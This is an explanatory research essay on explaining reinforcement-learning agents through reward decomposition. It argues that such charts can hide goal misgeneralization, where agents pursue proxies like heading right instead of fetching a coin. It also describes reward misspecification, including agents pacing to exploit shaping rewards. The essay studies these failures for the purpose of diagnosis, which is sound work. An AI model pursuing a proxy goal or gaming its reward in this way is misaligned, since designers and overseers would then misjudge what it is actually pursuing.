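# Explaining an agent by its designer's reward or by the objective it learned

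## What an agent is rewarded for and what it learns to pursue

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Engineers use it to build programs that play games and control robots. Most of these agents now run on large neural networks, so nobody can find the reasons for an action by reading the code. Explainable reinforcement learning is a field of research that tries to supply those reasons. Many of its explanations refer to the rewards the designer chose, for example that the agent turned left because it expects more reward for safety that way. Explaining an action this way assumes that the agent pursues what its designer rewarded, which may not be true. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect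 a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) formalizes this in the usual way, as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state. The designer writes the reward function and, in doing so, tries to express what they want the agent to do, which is the intended objective. The number the function returns is the specified reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions.

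Take a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts on square 2 and can step left or right, and its state records only which square it occupies. A coin on square 4 pays 10 and a token on square 1 pays 3. Reaching either one ends the episode, and all other steps pay nothing. Later rewards count for less: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The Q-value of an action is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

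Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s, a ]

With γ at 0.9, stepping right from square 2 has a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and stepping left has a Q-value of 3, so an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value goes right. With γ at 0.2, the Q-values are 2 for right and 3 for left, so the same agent goes left.

The agent has to learn these numbers. In Q-learning, a standard method, it corrects its estimate after every step:

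Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The first time the agent steps from square 3 onto the coin, its estimate for that step rises to 5. The next time it steps from square 2 to square 3, its estimate for that earlier step rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. Repeated updates spread the coin's value back to the earlier step in this way until the two estimates settle at 10 and 9. These estimates are fitted to the training corridor, so if someone swaps the coin and the token after training has stopped, the agent's estimate for stepping right from square 2 is still 9, though the step now leads to a discounted reward of only 2.7.

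A small table can hold the Q-values for a corridor, but a video game needs a neural network to approximate them. In both cases, a value-based agent selects the action with the highest Q-value, as *GUIDE* (2024) describes. Other agents commonly have two parts, which *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes as an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Suppose the critic values square 2 at 6 and square 3 at 10. The actor steps right from square 2 and receives no immediate reward, but the discounted value of square 3 is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 3 more than the critic's estimate for square 2. This difference, called the temporal-difference error, makes the actor more likely to step right from square 2 in future and raises the critic's estimate for that square.

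Once training stops, the actor in an actor-critic agent can run without the critic. This matters for any explanation that cites expected reward, including reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into parts for named components of the reward. Some agents choose actions directly from their Q-values, but in an actor-critic agent the critic's estimates only helped to train the actor, which chooses the actions. The actor's choices may since have diverged from those estimates.

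### Three ways for an agent to go wrong

Sometimes the reward itself is at fault, which is called reward misspecification. Suppose the designer of the corridor wants the agent to fetch the coin and adds 3 points for every step to the right to speed it up. With γ at 0.9, walking straight to the coin is now worth 14.7, but pacing between squares 2 and 3 forever is worth about 15.8. An agent that paces has learned to pursue exactly the reward its designer wrote. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy trace many such errors to people mixing means with ends by writing their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, as the designer did here.

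The other two failures can occur with a faultless reward, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, gaining reward for a correct sphere and losing it for a wrong one. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they instead swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully past every obstacle and followed the bot from one penalty to the next, although its observations included the rewards it was losing. This is goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skills in the new conditions but used them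 to pursue a proxy goal, following the bot, that had coincided with reward in training. It did worse than an agent that does nothing or moves at random, which usually ends this game with a score of 0 or 1.

To distinguish skilled pursuit of a wrong goal from malfunction, Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses about what produced a trajectory τ, the agent's sequence of states and actions. The first probability, p_agt(τ), is the chance of seeing τ if the behaviour comes from something that optimizes a reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the chance of seeing τ if it comes from a fixed rule with no aim, averaged over many such rules. They define a policy as undergoing goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average.

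Shah and colleagues use a definition that does not depend on reinforcement learning, and they add a condition that the system must still have the capabilities the intended goal requires in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring them out. The corridor agent does not meet this condition because its state leaves out the coin's position, so no tuning would let it follow a coin that moves. Its error after the swap is therefore a capability failure, even if its walk to the right looks purposeful.

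### What "the agent's goal" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three things. One is the behavioural objective, the reward function that the agent's behaviour appears to optimize. Shah and colleagues use a similar notion, in which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, even if the system has no internal representation of the goal and no "desire" to pursue it. The same behaviour can fit several goals. The coin agent might have been heading right or towards the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments, which favoured the first explanation.

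"Goal" can also refer to the situations to which an agent's Q-values or critic assign high value. A goal in this sense stays close to behaviour in an agent that acts on its Q-values, but it can diverge from behaviour in an actor-critic agent. Langosco and colleagues report that the actor and the critic of their coin agent learned different proxy goals.

The most demanding sense is a goal represented in the network, meaning a pattern of internal activity that stands for some target and steers the agent towards it, so that altering the pattern would send the agent elsewhere. A capable agent may have no such pattern, because a large stock of reflexes, each fitted to one kind of situation, can produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay on which drives training favours, treats a "motivation" as a model of input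 and output that helps to predict decisions, and does not claim that the system contains a corresponding mechanism. Much confusion about explanations comes from switching between these senses, for example by reading a chart of value estimates as a statement about what the agent is pursuing.

### What explanations are for

Developers use explanations of agents to find faults, operators use them to predict what an agent will do next, and others use them to decide whether to trust it. A wrong account of the agent's goal undermines all three uses. Suppose we explain that the coin agent moves right "because it expects the coin reward there". When the agent misses a coin in the middle of a level, a developer will suspect a problem with its vision or jumping, when the fix is to train it on more varied levels. An operator will predict that it stops for the coin. Someone deciding whether to deploy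 it will take its perfect record in training as evidence that it collects coins.

These people need a faithful explanation, one that describes what actually produced the action, rather than just a plausible one. Saulières reports a similar distinction in the wider literature on explaining machine-learning models, between fidelity, the extent to which an explanation matches the model's decision process, and persuasibility, how satisfied users are with the explanation. The two can differ greatly. On the training levels, "it is going to the coin" and "it is going right" predict the same steps, but most people would probably find the coin explanation more convincing.

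Researchers have not tested methods for explaining reinforcement-learning agents much. Of the 238 papers Saulières reviews, only 55 include a user study, and only 55 compare their method with another in terms of explainability. Even a good user study mostly shows how people interpret an explanation. Testing whether the explanation is true of the agent requires changing the agent or its surroundings, for instance by moving the coin.

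An explanation that takes the specified reward as the agent's goal therefore tacitly assumes that the agent learned to pursue that reward. If it learned to pursue something else, it is hard to know how much of the explanation still holds. Researchers disagree about how often the assumption holds, and so about how serious this problem is.

### Does a trained agent aim at reward?

The argument that an agent learns to pursue what it is rewarded for starts with how the field defines its problem. Saulières introduces the subject by writing, "The agent's goal is to maximize its cumulative reward", and textbooks use similar words. The definition also has some mathematical support. Under suitable conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, methods such as Q-learning provably arrive at a policy that maximizes the specified reward. The corridor agent, for example,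 always goes for the coin once its estimates have settled.

Selection is another reason an agent might learn to pursue reward. Training strengthens whatever computations lead to reward, so a computation that chooses actions because they will bring reward should do very well. *The behavioral selection model* applies this argument to a simplified coding agent and finds reward-seeking among the "maximally fit" motivations. Reward-seeking would be especially useful in unfamiliar tasks, where the agent has no habit to rely on but can work out what would be rewarded. However, the same analysis finds other motivations equally fit, such as a mixture of narrower drives that together happen to produce maximum reward.

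The best-known statement of the opposing view is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner examines what reward does mechanically, using the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that were active then, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. This process need not create a computation aimed at the button. If the robot later discovers what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press the button itself.

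Turner answers the argument from selection with an example in which an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so it cannot by itself favour an agent that cares about reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making them want fitness. The convergence proofs assume that the agent tries everything, which no real agent does.

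In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust the policy directly and build no model of the environment. The coin agent learned by such a method. The essay's stated scope excludes agents that act on Q-values, for which reward decomposition is the natural form of explanation.

Even within that scope, the conclusion does not always hold. In *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum discussion from October 2024, the writer Gwern describes a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network trained on this choice learns a habit of pulling left and keeps doing so if the levers swap roles. A recurrent network, which has a memory, can be trained by the same method, with its past rewards as input and the levers swapping roles from time to time. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever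 perhaps five times and then switches, without any change to its weights. The training method was model-free, yet it produced a policy that tracks reward. Whether reward becomes the target therefore depends on the architecture, the data and the amount of training.

Part of the disagreement is verbal. Turner recounts a dispute with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, over whether reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward. A commenter suggested that the two meant different things, since reward is the target of the training process but the resulting policy may pursue something else. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about trained policies. In a review of the essay, Olli Järviniemi says he expects various forms of reward-seeking to be very likely, but holds that this is an empirical claim that needs an argument and does not follow from the definition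 of reinforcement learning. The evidence supports his position better than either extreme.

The distinction that matters for explaining behaviour differs slightly from Turner's. His "reward optimizer" would choose reward without the coin over the coin without reward. An agent that goes to the coin wherever it lies is not a reward optimizer in this sense, but an explanation based on the coin reward would predict its behaviour well. The same explanation fails for an agent that runs to the right-hand end of the level. These agents are indistinguishable on the training levels, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a sequel to the 2025 essay, warns that identical behaviour in training can lead to "radically different outcomes in deployment" depending on the motive behind it. The specified reward is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about what an agent pursues, and only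 situations that separate the coin, the reward and the end of the level can test it.

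## How reward decomposition explains an action

Reward decomposition is the most developed way of explaining an agent's action by the reward its designer specified. A Q-value normally combines all parts of the reward into a single number. If an agent in a racing game swerves, its Q-value for swerving was presumably higher than for driving straight on, but that doesn't show whether the agent was heading for the finish or avoiding an obstacle. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, propose keeping the parts of the reward separate during training, so that the agent learns a Q-value for each part. Designers often write the reward as a sum already. The reward for the video game Dota 2, for example, adds up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

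### Splitting the reward and the Q-value

Let C be a set of named reward components. The designer writes the reward as a sum over them, and the Q-value then splits in the same way:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), summed over all c in C

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over all c in C

Each Q_c is a Q-value that counts only component c. The second equation follows from the first because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It holds for any policy, as long as every Q_c is defined for that same policy.

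The reward in the corridor from the previous section has two components, the coin on square 4 and the token on square 1. For an agent that heads for the coin, with γ at 0.9, stepping right from square 2 has a coin value of 9 and a token value of 0, while stepping left has a coin value of 0 and a token value of 3. The totals are still 9 and 3, but a chart of the separate values, known as reward bars, also shows that the agent gives up the token to get the coin.

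### Three rules for learning the components

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning rules. After every step, each rule updates all the components in the same form:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α[ r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) ]

The rules differ only in the next action a′ that they plug into this update. That choice determines whose future the components describe.

| Rule | Next action a′ | Policy that each Q_c describes |
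|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component c alone | A different policy for each component |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes next in training | The training policy, including its random exploration |
| drQ | The best action for the sum of all components | The policy that always takes the action with the highest total |

Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) learns a separate value for each reward component, and the agent acts on the sum. Each value converges to what an agent could earn if that component were the only reward. In the corridor, stepping right from square 2 has a token value of 2.43, because an agent rewarded only for the token could still turn round at square 3. Adding the coin value of 9 gives 11.43, which is more than any policy can earn from there.

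The error also stops the agent from collecting anything. At square 3, stepping onto the coin is worth 10 and ends the episode. Stepping back to square 2 appears to be worth 10.8, made up of 8.1 for the coin and 2.7 for the token, so the agent steps back. At square 2 it prefers to go right again, by 11.43 to 3, so it paces between the two squares forever.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) traces this kind of behaviour to taking the maximum for each component before adding, although the agent can take only one action at a time. In the paper's example, an agent can take reward r₁, take reward r₂ or stay put. Under this rule, it stays put forever if γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If the two rewards are equal, this happens for any γ above 0.5.

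Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) designed HRA to speed up learning, not to explain actions. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, they were willing to accept a good policy in place of an optimal one, and their agent reached above-human scores in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In a simpler fruit-collecting task, the version of HRA that worked best learned how much reward each fruit would bring to an agent moving at random, and then chose the action with the highest sum. Those components add up correctly, but a chart of them would describe the randomly moving agent rather than the one that chose the action.

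drSARSA avoids HRA's inconsistency because all its components refer to one policy. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed the underlying scheme for a group of subagents that each learn from their own reward. They found that it leads to a globally optimal policy, whereas letting each subagent run ordinary Q-learning does not. The difficulty for explanation is that drSARSA's values include the random actions an agent takes to explore, which people usually switch off after training. If the corridor agent steps the wrong way one time in ten during training, its values for stepping right from square 2 settle at about 8.74 for the coin and 0.03 for the token, although the finished agent will never reach the token. Exploring less does not solve this, since an explanation compares the chosen action with worse ones and the agent has to try those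 to learn their values.

drQ, or decomposed reward Q-learning, adds up the components first, finds the action with the highest total in the new state, and uses that action to update every component. At square 3 this action is a step right, so drQ arrives at the correct values of 9 and 0 for stepping right from square 2.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues took drQ's update from earlier work on cooperating agents and were the first to prove that it converges correctly. Under the standard conditions for Q-learning, each Q_c(s, a) converges with probability 1 to the value of component c under π*, the policy that is optimal for the total reward. The agent must store its values in a table and update every state-action pair infinitely often. The learning rates α for each pair must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as in the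 sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The usual convergence proofs for Q-learning rely on the update being a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates and so moves them towards a single answer. drQ's update of a component does not appear to be a contraction early in training, when the action with the highest total can still change. However, the totals converge by the usual proof, and the authors show that after a finite number of updates the component updates also become a contraction, with the correct component values as its fixed point.

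This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Juozapaitis and colleagues offer a version for them called drDQN, but could check its accuracy only by experiment. The theorem also requires the agent to keep visiting every state, so it does not apply to situations the agent never met in training, which are the ones where a proxy goal would become apparent.

### Comparing two actions

Users often want to know why an agent chose one action over another. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, answer with a reward difference explanation, or RDX, which subtracts the two actions' values component by component:

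Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, use this method on a robot arm that has to pick up objects of a certain shape in a set order of colours. In one example, the robot preferred a blue cube, with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, to a red cube with values of 0.017 and 0.745. The blue cube's value was therefore 0.540 higher for colour and 0.229 lower for shape. A language model summarised the numbers by saying that the robot preferred the blue cube for its colour. But both objects were cubes, so the difference in shape value must come from an error in the estimates or from what the robot expected to pick up later. Readers can easily mistake a bar's label, which refers to a type of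 reward, for a property of the object in front of the robot.

With many components, an RDX becomes hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, picks out the few that decide the matter. Take an invented spacecraft that fires its main engine when it could have done nothing, with these differences in favour of firing:

| Distance to pad | Velocity | Leg contact | Fuel | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
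| +5 | +4 | +1 | −6 | −1 |

The differences add up to +3, so the agent prefers to fire. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the disadvantage d as the total size of the negative differences, which here is 6 + 1 = 7. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds d. Distance alone gives 5, but distance and velocity together give 9, so MSX⁺ is {distance, velocity}.

A user might then ask why distance alone was not enough reason to fire. The method answers by removing the smallest member of MSX⁺, which leaves a total of 9 − 4 = 5. This total is the just-insufficient advantage, v. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds v. Fuel alone, at 6, exceeds 5, so MSX⁻ is {fuel}. The agent fires because it expects to gain on distance and velocity, and it needs both gains to outweigh the expected loss on fuel. The explanation leaves out leg contact and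 angle.

These explanations can be very short. Erwig and colleagues tested theirs on an agent with nine types of reward that collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random. For the vast majority of action pairs, a single type was enough to justify preferring one action to the other.

The length of an explanation also depends on how the designer divides the reward. Suppose the designer of the spacecraft had split distance into a horizontal and a vertical part, each with a difference of +2.5. MSX⁺ would consist of velocity and both parts of distance, v would rise to 6.5, and MSX⁻ would consist of fuel and angle. The explanation would grow from three reasons to five, though the spacecraft would behave exactly as before. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that there are infinitely many ways to decompose a reward function.

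Sometimes a language model, not the designer, splits the reward into components. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain agents, gives a model the reward function's code and a short description of the task, and the model returns a list of named components. The model derives these components from the designer's code, and nobody has looked for them in the trained agent.

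### What the method caught in two case studies

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules on two small problems. One, CliffWorld, is a grid containing cliffs, gold bars, monsters and treasure. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, a monster or a treasure. The best route goes around and along a range of cliffs to the larger of two treasures. Because the grid is small, the researchers could compute exactly what any policy would earn from each reward component. They did this for the agent's current policy at each stage of training and compared the results with the values the agent had learned.

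The neural-network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best route, and their component values were almost exactly right, so the distortion from exploration was negligible in this task. HRA failed to learn the route, and its values stayed far from the correct ones. In the cell just below the treasure, where it should have gone up, the HRA agent kept moving into the wall on its right until the episode ran out.

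The component values explained this strange behaviour. HRA's estimate for the treasure was close to that of the other agents, but it added a large value for gold to every action that did not end the episode. HRA calculated the gold value separately, as if the agent could still fetch the gold among the cliffs, and the treasure value as if the agent would go up later. The agent did neither and stayed put, for the same reason that the HRA agent in the corridor paces.

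A chart of Q-values can accurately show how the agent chose an action and still be wrong about what will happen. The gold bar represented gold that the agent would never collect, but the agent did choose its action by adding up the values in the chart. With drQ, the chart is accurate about both once the values have converged.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used HRA in a simulated highway and checked that the agent learned about as well as one trained on the undivided reward. Performance alone would not show whether the agent's separate components reflect what it will do, because an agent can drive well even if its components estimate rewards for actions it will never take.

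The other test was Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down safely. Landing earns 100 points and crashing loses 100. The standard task also includes shaping rewards, extra rewards that guide learning, for staying upright, slowing down, approaching the pad and touching the ground with the legs. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land reliably, but the researchers were surprised to find that the agents' decisions depended mainly on the shaping rewards. In a typical state near the pad, where they expected avoiding a crash to matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the rewards for velocity and distance to the pad. The reward for the actual task hardly mattered there or at most other decision points they examined.

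This is useful to a designer because an agent that chooses actions mainly for their shaping rewards may neglect the task if the two conflict. But the crash bar can be small even when the agent's policy is good at avoiding crashes, because an RDX compares two actions for a single step and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A spacecraft that skips one burst of its engine can usually fire at the next step, so both actions may lead to nearly the same risk of a crash.

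HRA's agent never learned to land and crashed on purpose, in the sense that its values favoured crashing. The RDX showed that the agent preferred doing nothing because firing an engine would bring penalties for fuel, speed and instability, which a quick crash would cut short. The researchers also found large positive values for components that can only be negative, such as the velocity penalty. They traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It had produced small positive errors early in training, and later updates amplified them. The mistake would have been very hard to spot in a single combined Q-value.

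The method revealed these real faults by comparing an agent's values with what the designer knew about the reward. The evidence comes from two simple environments and a few decisions that the method's inventors chose to present, so it shows what an expert can discover with these charts but not how often an expert would do so.

### Agents with a separate actor

Q-learning picks an action by comparing the values of all of them, which is impractical for a robot joint that can apply any force within a range. Engineers generally use actor-critic methods for such tasks. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend decomposition to these methods with a three-step recipe:

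1. Give the critic one output for each reward component.
2. Update each output by the algorithm's usual rule, using only that component's reward.
3. Add up the outputs and use the total to train the actor.

They applied the method to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also rewards the actor for keeping its actions somewhat random. This bonus becomes one more component. The critic's update takes the next action from the actor, so all components describe the actor's current policy. As with drSARSA, that policy includes randomness that the researchers switched off when they evaluated the agent.

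A direct application of the recipe performed clearly worse than SAC across eight simulated tasks. SAC keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component made the totals too low, so the researchers instead took all the components from whichever critic had the lower total. They also added a technique for balancing conflicting updates to the network. With both changes, the decomposed agent did slightly better than SAC overall. The balancing takes much more computation, though, and on one walking task it cut training from 142 steps per second to 26.

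For continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues measure how much each component matters by its influence:

I_c(s) = λ‖∇Q(s, a) − ∇Q₋c(s, a)‖

Here Q₋c is the total without component c, λ is a step size, and the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change of action would raise the value fastest. Influence measures how much removing a component would change the direction in which training pushes the action. A component that gives a reward of 100 whatever the agent does has a tall bar but no influence. In Lunar Lander, the shaping rewards for position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training, which agrees with the earlier finding.

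The most convincing example comes from a two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging it from trying to walk. They cut the penalty to a hundredth of its full weight, then raised it gradually, and the robot made significantly more progress early in training. This is better evidence than a chart alone because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed.

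In other cases the bars exposed problems with the agent's inputs or estimates. A trained lander's forecast of its landing reward went flat after touchdown, when it should have risen as the reward came closer. The simulator waits many steps before giving this reward, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait, so the agent could not tell how much time had passed. Once the researchers added an input that tracked the time since the craft stopped moving, the correlation between forecast and outcome rose from 0.52 to nearly 1. They also found positive values for the crash penalty, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had for other penalties. Forcing these values to be negative made the bars easier to interpret but had no effect on how well the agent learned to land, so a bar can evidently be wrong without harming the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

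MacGlashan and colleagues caution that "value estimates represent an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". They add that the components are less closely linked to the agent's decisions in methods that train the actor on the rewards it actually collected. SAC trains its actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so the critic's components are more relevant to those decisions.

A separate network can also learn to predict the reward components after the agent is trained, leaving the agent unchanged. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) runs a finished policy many times in a simulator, records how much of each reward component follows each action, and trains a network to predict these amounts. The paper tests this on a controller that sets the picture quality of streamed video. The controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another that looked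 almost the same. A standard method that ranks the most important inputs gave the same ranking for both. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would make the video stall in one situation but not the other.

That answer is helpful to an operator. But the predictions come from a network that was not used to make the decision, and the same procedure works for any fixed policy, however it was produced. Such explanations are strictly forecasts of what the controller's actions will lead to, though Patel and colleagues describe them as a view of what it is optimizing.

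### How widely researchers use it

Explanations based on reward are a small part of the field. Saulières's survey, which covers papers up to 2024, includes 90 works that explain single actions. Ten of these explain an action by the reward the agent expects, and eight use reward decomposition. Most of the eight combine it with another method, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected the agent's choice.

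*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the expected outcome by time step, which shows when a reward should arrive. This can complement reward decomposition, which splits the reward by type. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for communications engineers, lists reward decomposition first among the methods for explaining reinforcement learning and uses drQ as the main example.

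The reward components in these charts are the designer's objectives, and they are also the agent's only if it learned to pursue them. The mathematics doesn't establish that it did, but people usually interpret the charts as if it does. In an earlier survey of the field, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) write that showing which parts of the reward contributed to behaviour provides information "in terms of the agent's objectives".

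## Why a reward-based explanation can miss a proxy goal

Reward bars can match everything that happens in training and still give the wrong reason for an action. A bar labelled "coin" is named after the reward the designer used to train it. The network may have learned to predict that reward from the coin itself or from something that always accompanied the coin, and the bar looks the same in either case until one appears without the other.

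### A corridor where the coin moves

A new example corridor has five cells, numbered 0 to 4. In training, a coin worth 10 always lies on cell 4, and reaching it ends the episode. This is the only reward, so the chart has a single coin bar for each action. The agent observes the coin's position as well as its own. With γ at 0.9, stepping right from cell 1 reaches the coin on the third step, so the Q-value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Stepping left first delays the coin by two steps, which gives 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56. The agent goes right, and the chart attributes this choice to 1.54 of extra coin reward.

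These numbers could come from a network that bases its values on the distance to the coin or from one that bases them on the distance to the right-hand end. The two distances are equal in every training state, so both networks make the same predictions and the same errors, and the update rule cannot favour either.

Suppose someone now moves the coin to cell 0 without training the agent any further. From cell 1, the values are:

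| Coin on | Value | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 | Prediction of either network | 8.1 | 6.56 |
| Cell 0 | Prediction of the network that tracks the coin | 8.1 | 10 |
| Cell 0 | Prediction of the network that tracks the right-hand end | 8.1 | 6.56 |
| Cell 0 | What the agent that tracks the right-hand end really collects | 0 | 10 |

The agent that tracks the coin goes left, although its value for stepping right is still 8.1 because it could turn back and reach the coin on its third step. The agent that tracks the right-hand end goes right, away from the coin in the next cell, and finds nothing on cell 4. Whatever it does there, it heads right again as soon as it returns to cell 3, so it never collects the coin. Yet the explanation is still that the agent went right because it expected more coin reward, just as in training.

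The mistake comes from the bar's label. All three learning rules in the previous section train the coin component towards a target of r_coin + γQ_coin(s′, a′). The label "coin" comes only from r_coin, the reward that the environment gave during training. The formula does not restrict which inputs the network can use to predict that reward. After training stops, nothing corrects the prediction when the coin is missing.

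### Why a network might track the wrong feature

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to teach the agent robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not later. They consider both conditions weak, since almost every real-world task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, either because they depend on simpler features or because they lead to reward more often.

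Even the format of the input can affect which goal an agent learns. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay on a dish. One input channel, a grid of zeros and ones, marked the position of the cheese, and the researchers varied how many identical channels marked the dish. With one dish channel, standard training fairly reliably produced a mouse that sought the cheese, even if it had rarely seen cheese and dish apart. Extra channels made the mouse much more likely to go for the dish. The reward was the same in every version, so a reward bar would have been labelled "cheese" for all of these mice.

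Training history also affects which goals an agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that maze agents had consistent preferences between pairs of objects. A simple score for each object predicted which one the agents would prefer in about 90% of new pairs. However, these preferences depended on which features were salient and on what the agents had learned to seek earlier.

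An agent's own habits can also create a proxy. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, trained agents in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals will contain the reward. Once an agent takes a different path for each signal, it can infer the signal from its location and no longer needs to remember the colour. The researchers then added ice that made agents slip from one path to the other, and the agents could no longer choose the correct goal. The paper also proves that predicting rewards and transitions exactly in the states any given policy visits never requires more state variables than predicting them everywhere. It sometimes requires fewer, so a network that learns to ignore unnecessary inputs may ignore one that matters off the agent's usual route.

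*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives a later example that closely resembles the invented corridor. An agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and then open a door at the other. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, but reaching it without the key gives nothing. The agent always has the key by the time it nears the door, so its location is enough to predict the reward. If we start an agent that relies on location next to the door, without the key, it will go straight to the door. A bar showing its predicted door reward would be almost at full height, even though the agent would receive nothing.

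Suau notes that this risk is lower for off-policy methods, which learn from the trajectories of several policies. That favours drQ over drSARSA. But wider exploration helps only when the agent's behaviour causes the correlation. In the invented corridor, the coin lay on cell 4 whatever the agent did, so exploration could not have separated the coin from the right-hand end.

### When a chart reveals the proxy

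Sometimes the proxy is one of the named reward components. Suppose an agent in a maze collects keys and uses them to open chests, and the designer gives a reward for each chest and a small reward for each key. If the agent makes long detours for keys it does not need, the chart will show a large key bar and a small chest bar. The Lunar Lander charts similarly showed that shaping rewards dominated the agent's choices. Because the designer rewarded key collection in the maze, the fault there is closer to reward misspecification than to goal misgeneralization.

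The chart is much less helpful if the designer rewards only chests, as Langosco and colleagues did in their version of this game. An agent trained where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce can come to value every key, because each key soon led to a chest. When keys later become plentiful, the chart has no key bar, so it shows the value of a detour for a useless key as expected chest reward. Dividing the chest reward into more components, for example by room, would only spread the mislabelled value over more bars.

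Agents with a separate actor add another difficulty, because the chart's bars come from the critic. Suppose that in the corridor the critic tracks the coin but the actor has learned to head right. With the coin on cell 0, the chart shows 10 for left and 8.1 for right, and the agent goes right. A user would notice that the chart contradicts the action. But in training conditions the critic and the actor agree at every step, so the user can't tell from the chart that they depend on different things. The actor and critic in the coin experiment also followed different proxies.

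### What the bars get right, and how to test them

Reward decomposition has a good defence for agents that act directly on their Q-values, such as the drQ agents that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained, because the bars show the numbers these agents compare. If we lowered the corridor agent's coin value for stepping right by more than 1.54, the agent would go left. The bars therefore describe a real cause of the action, even when the agent tracks the right-hand end of the corridor.

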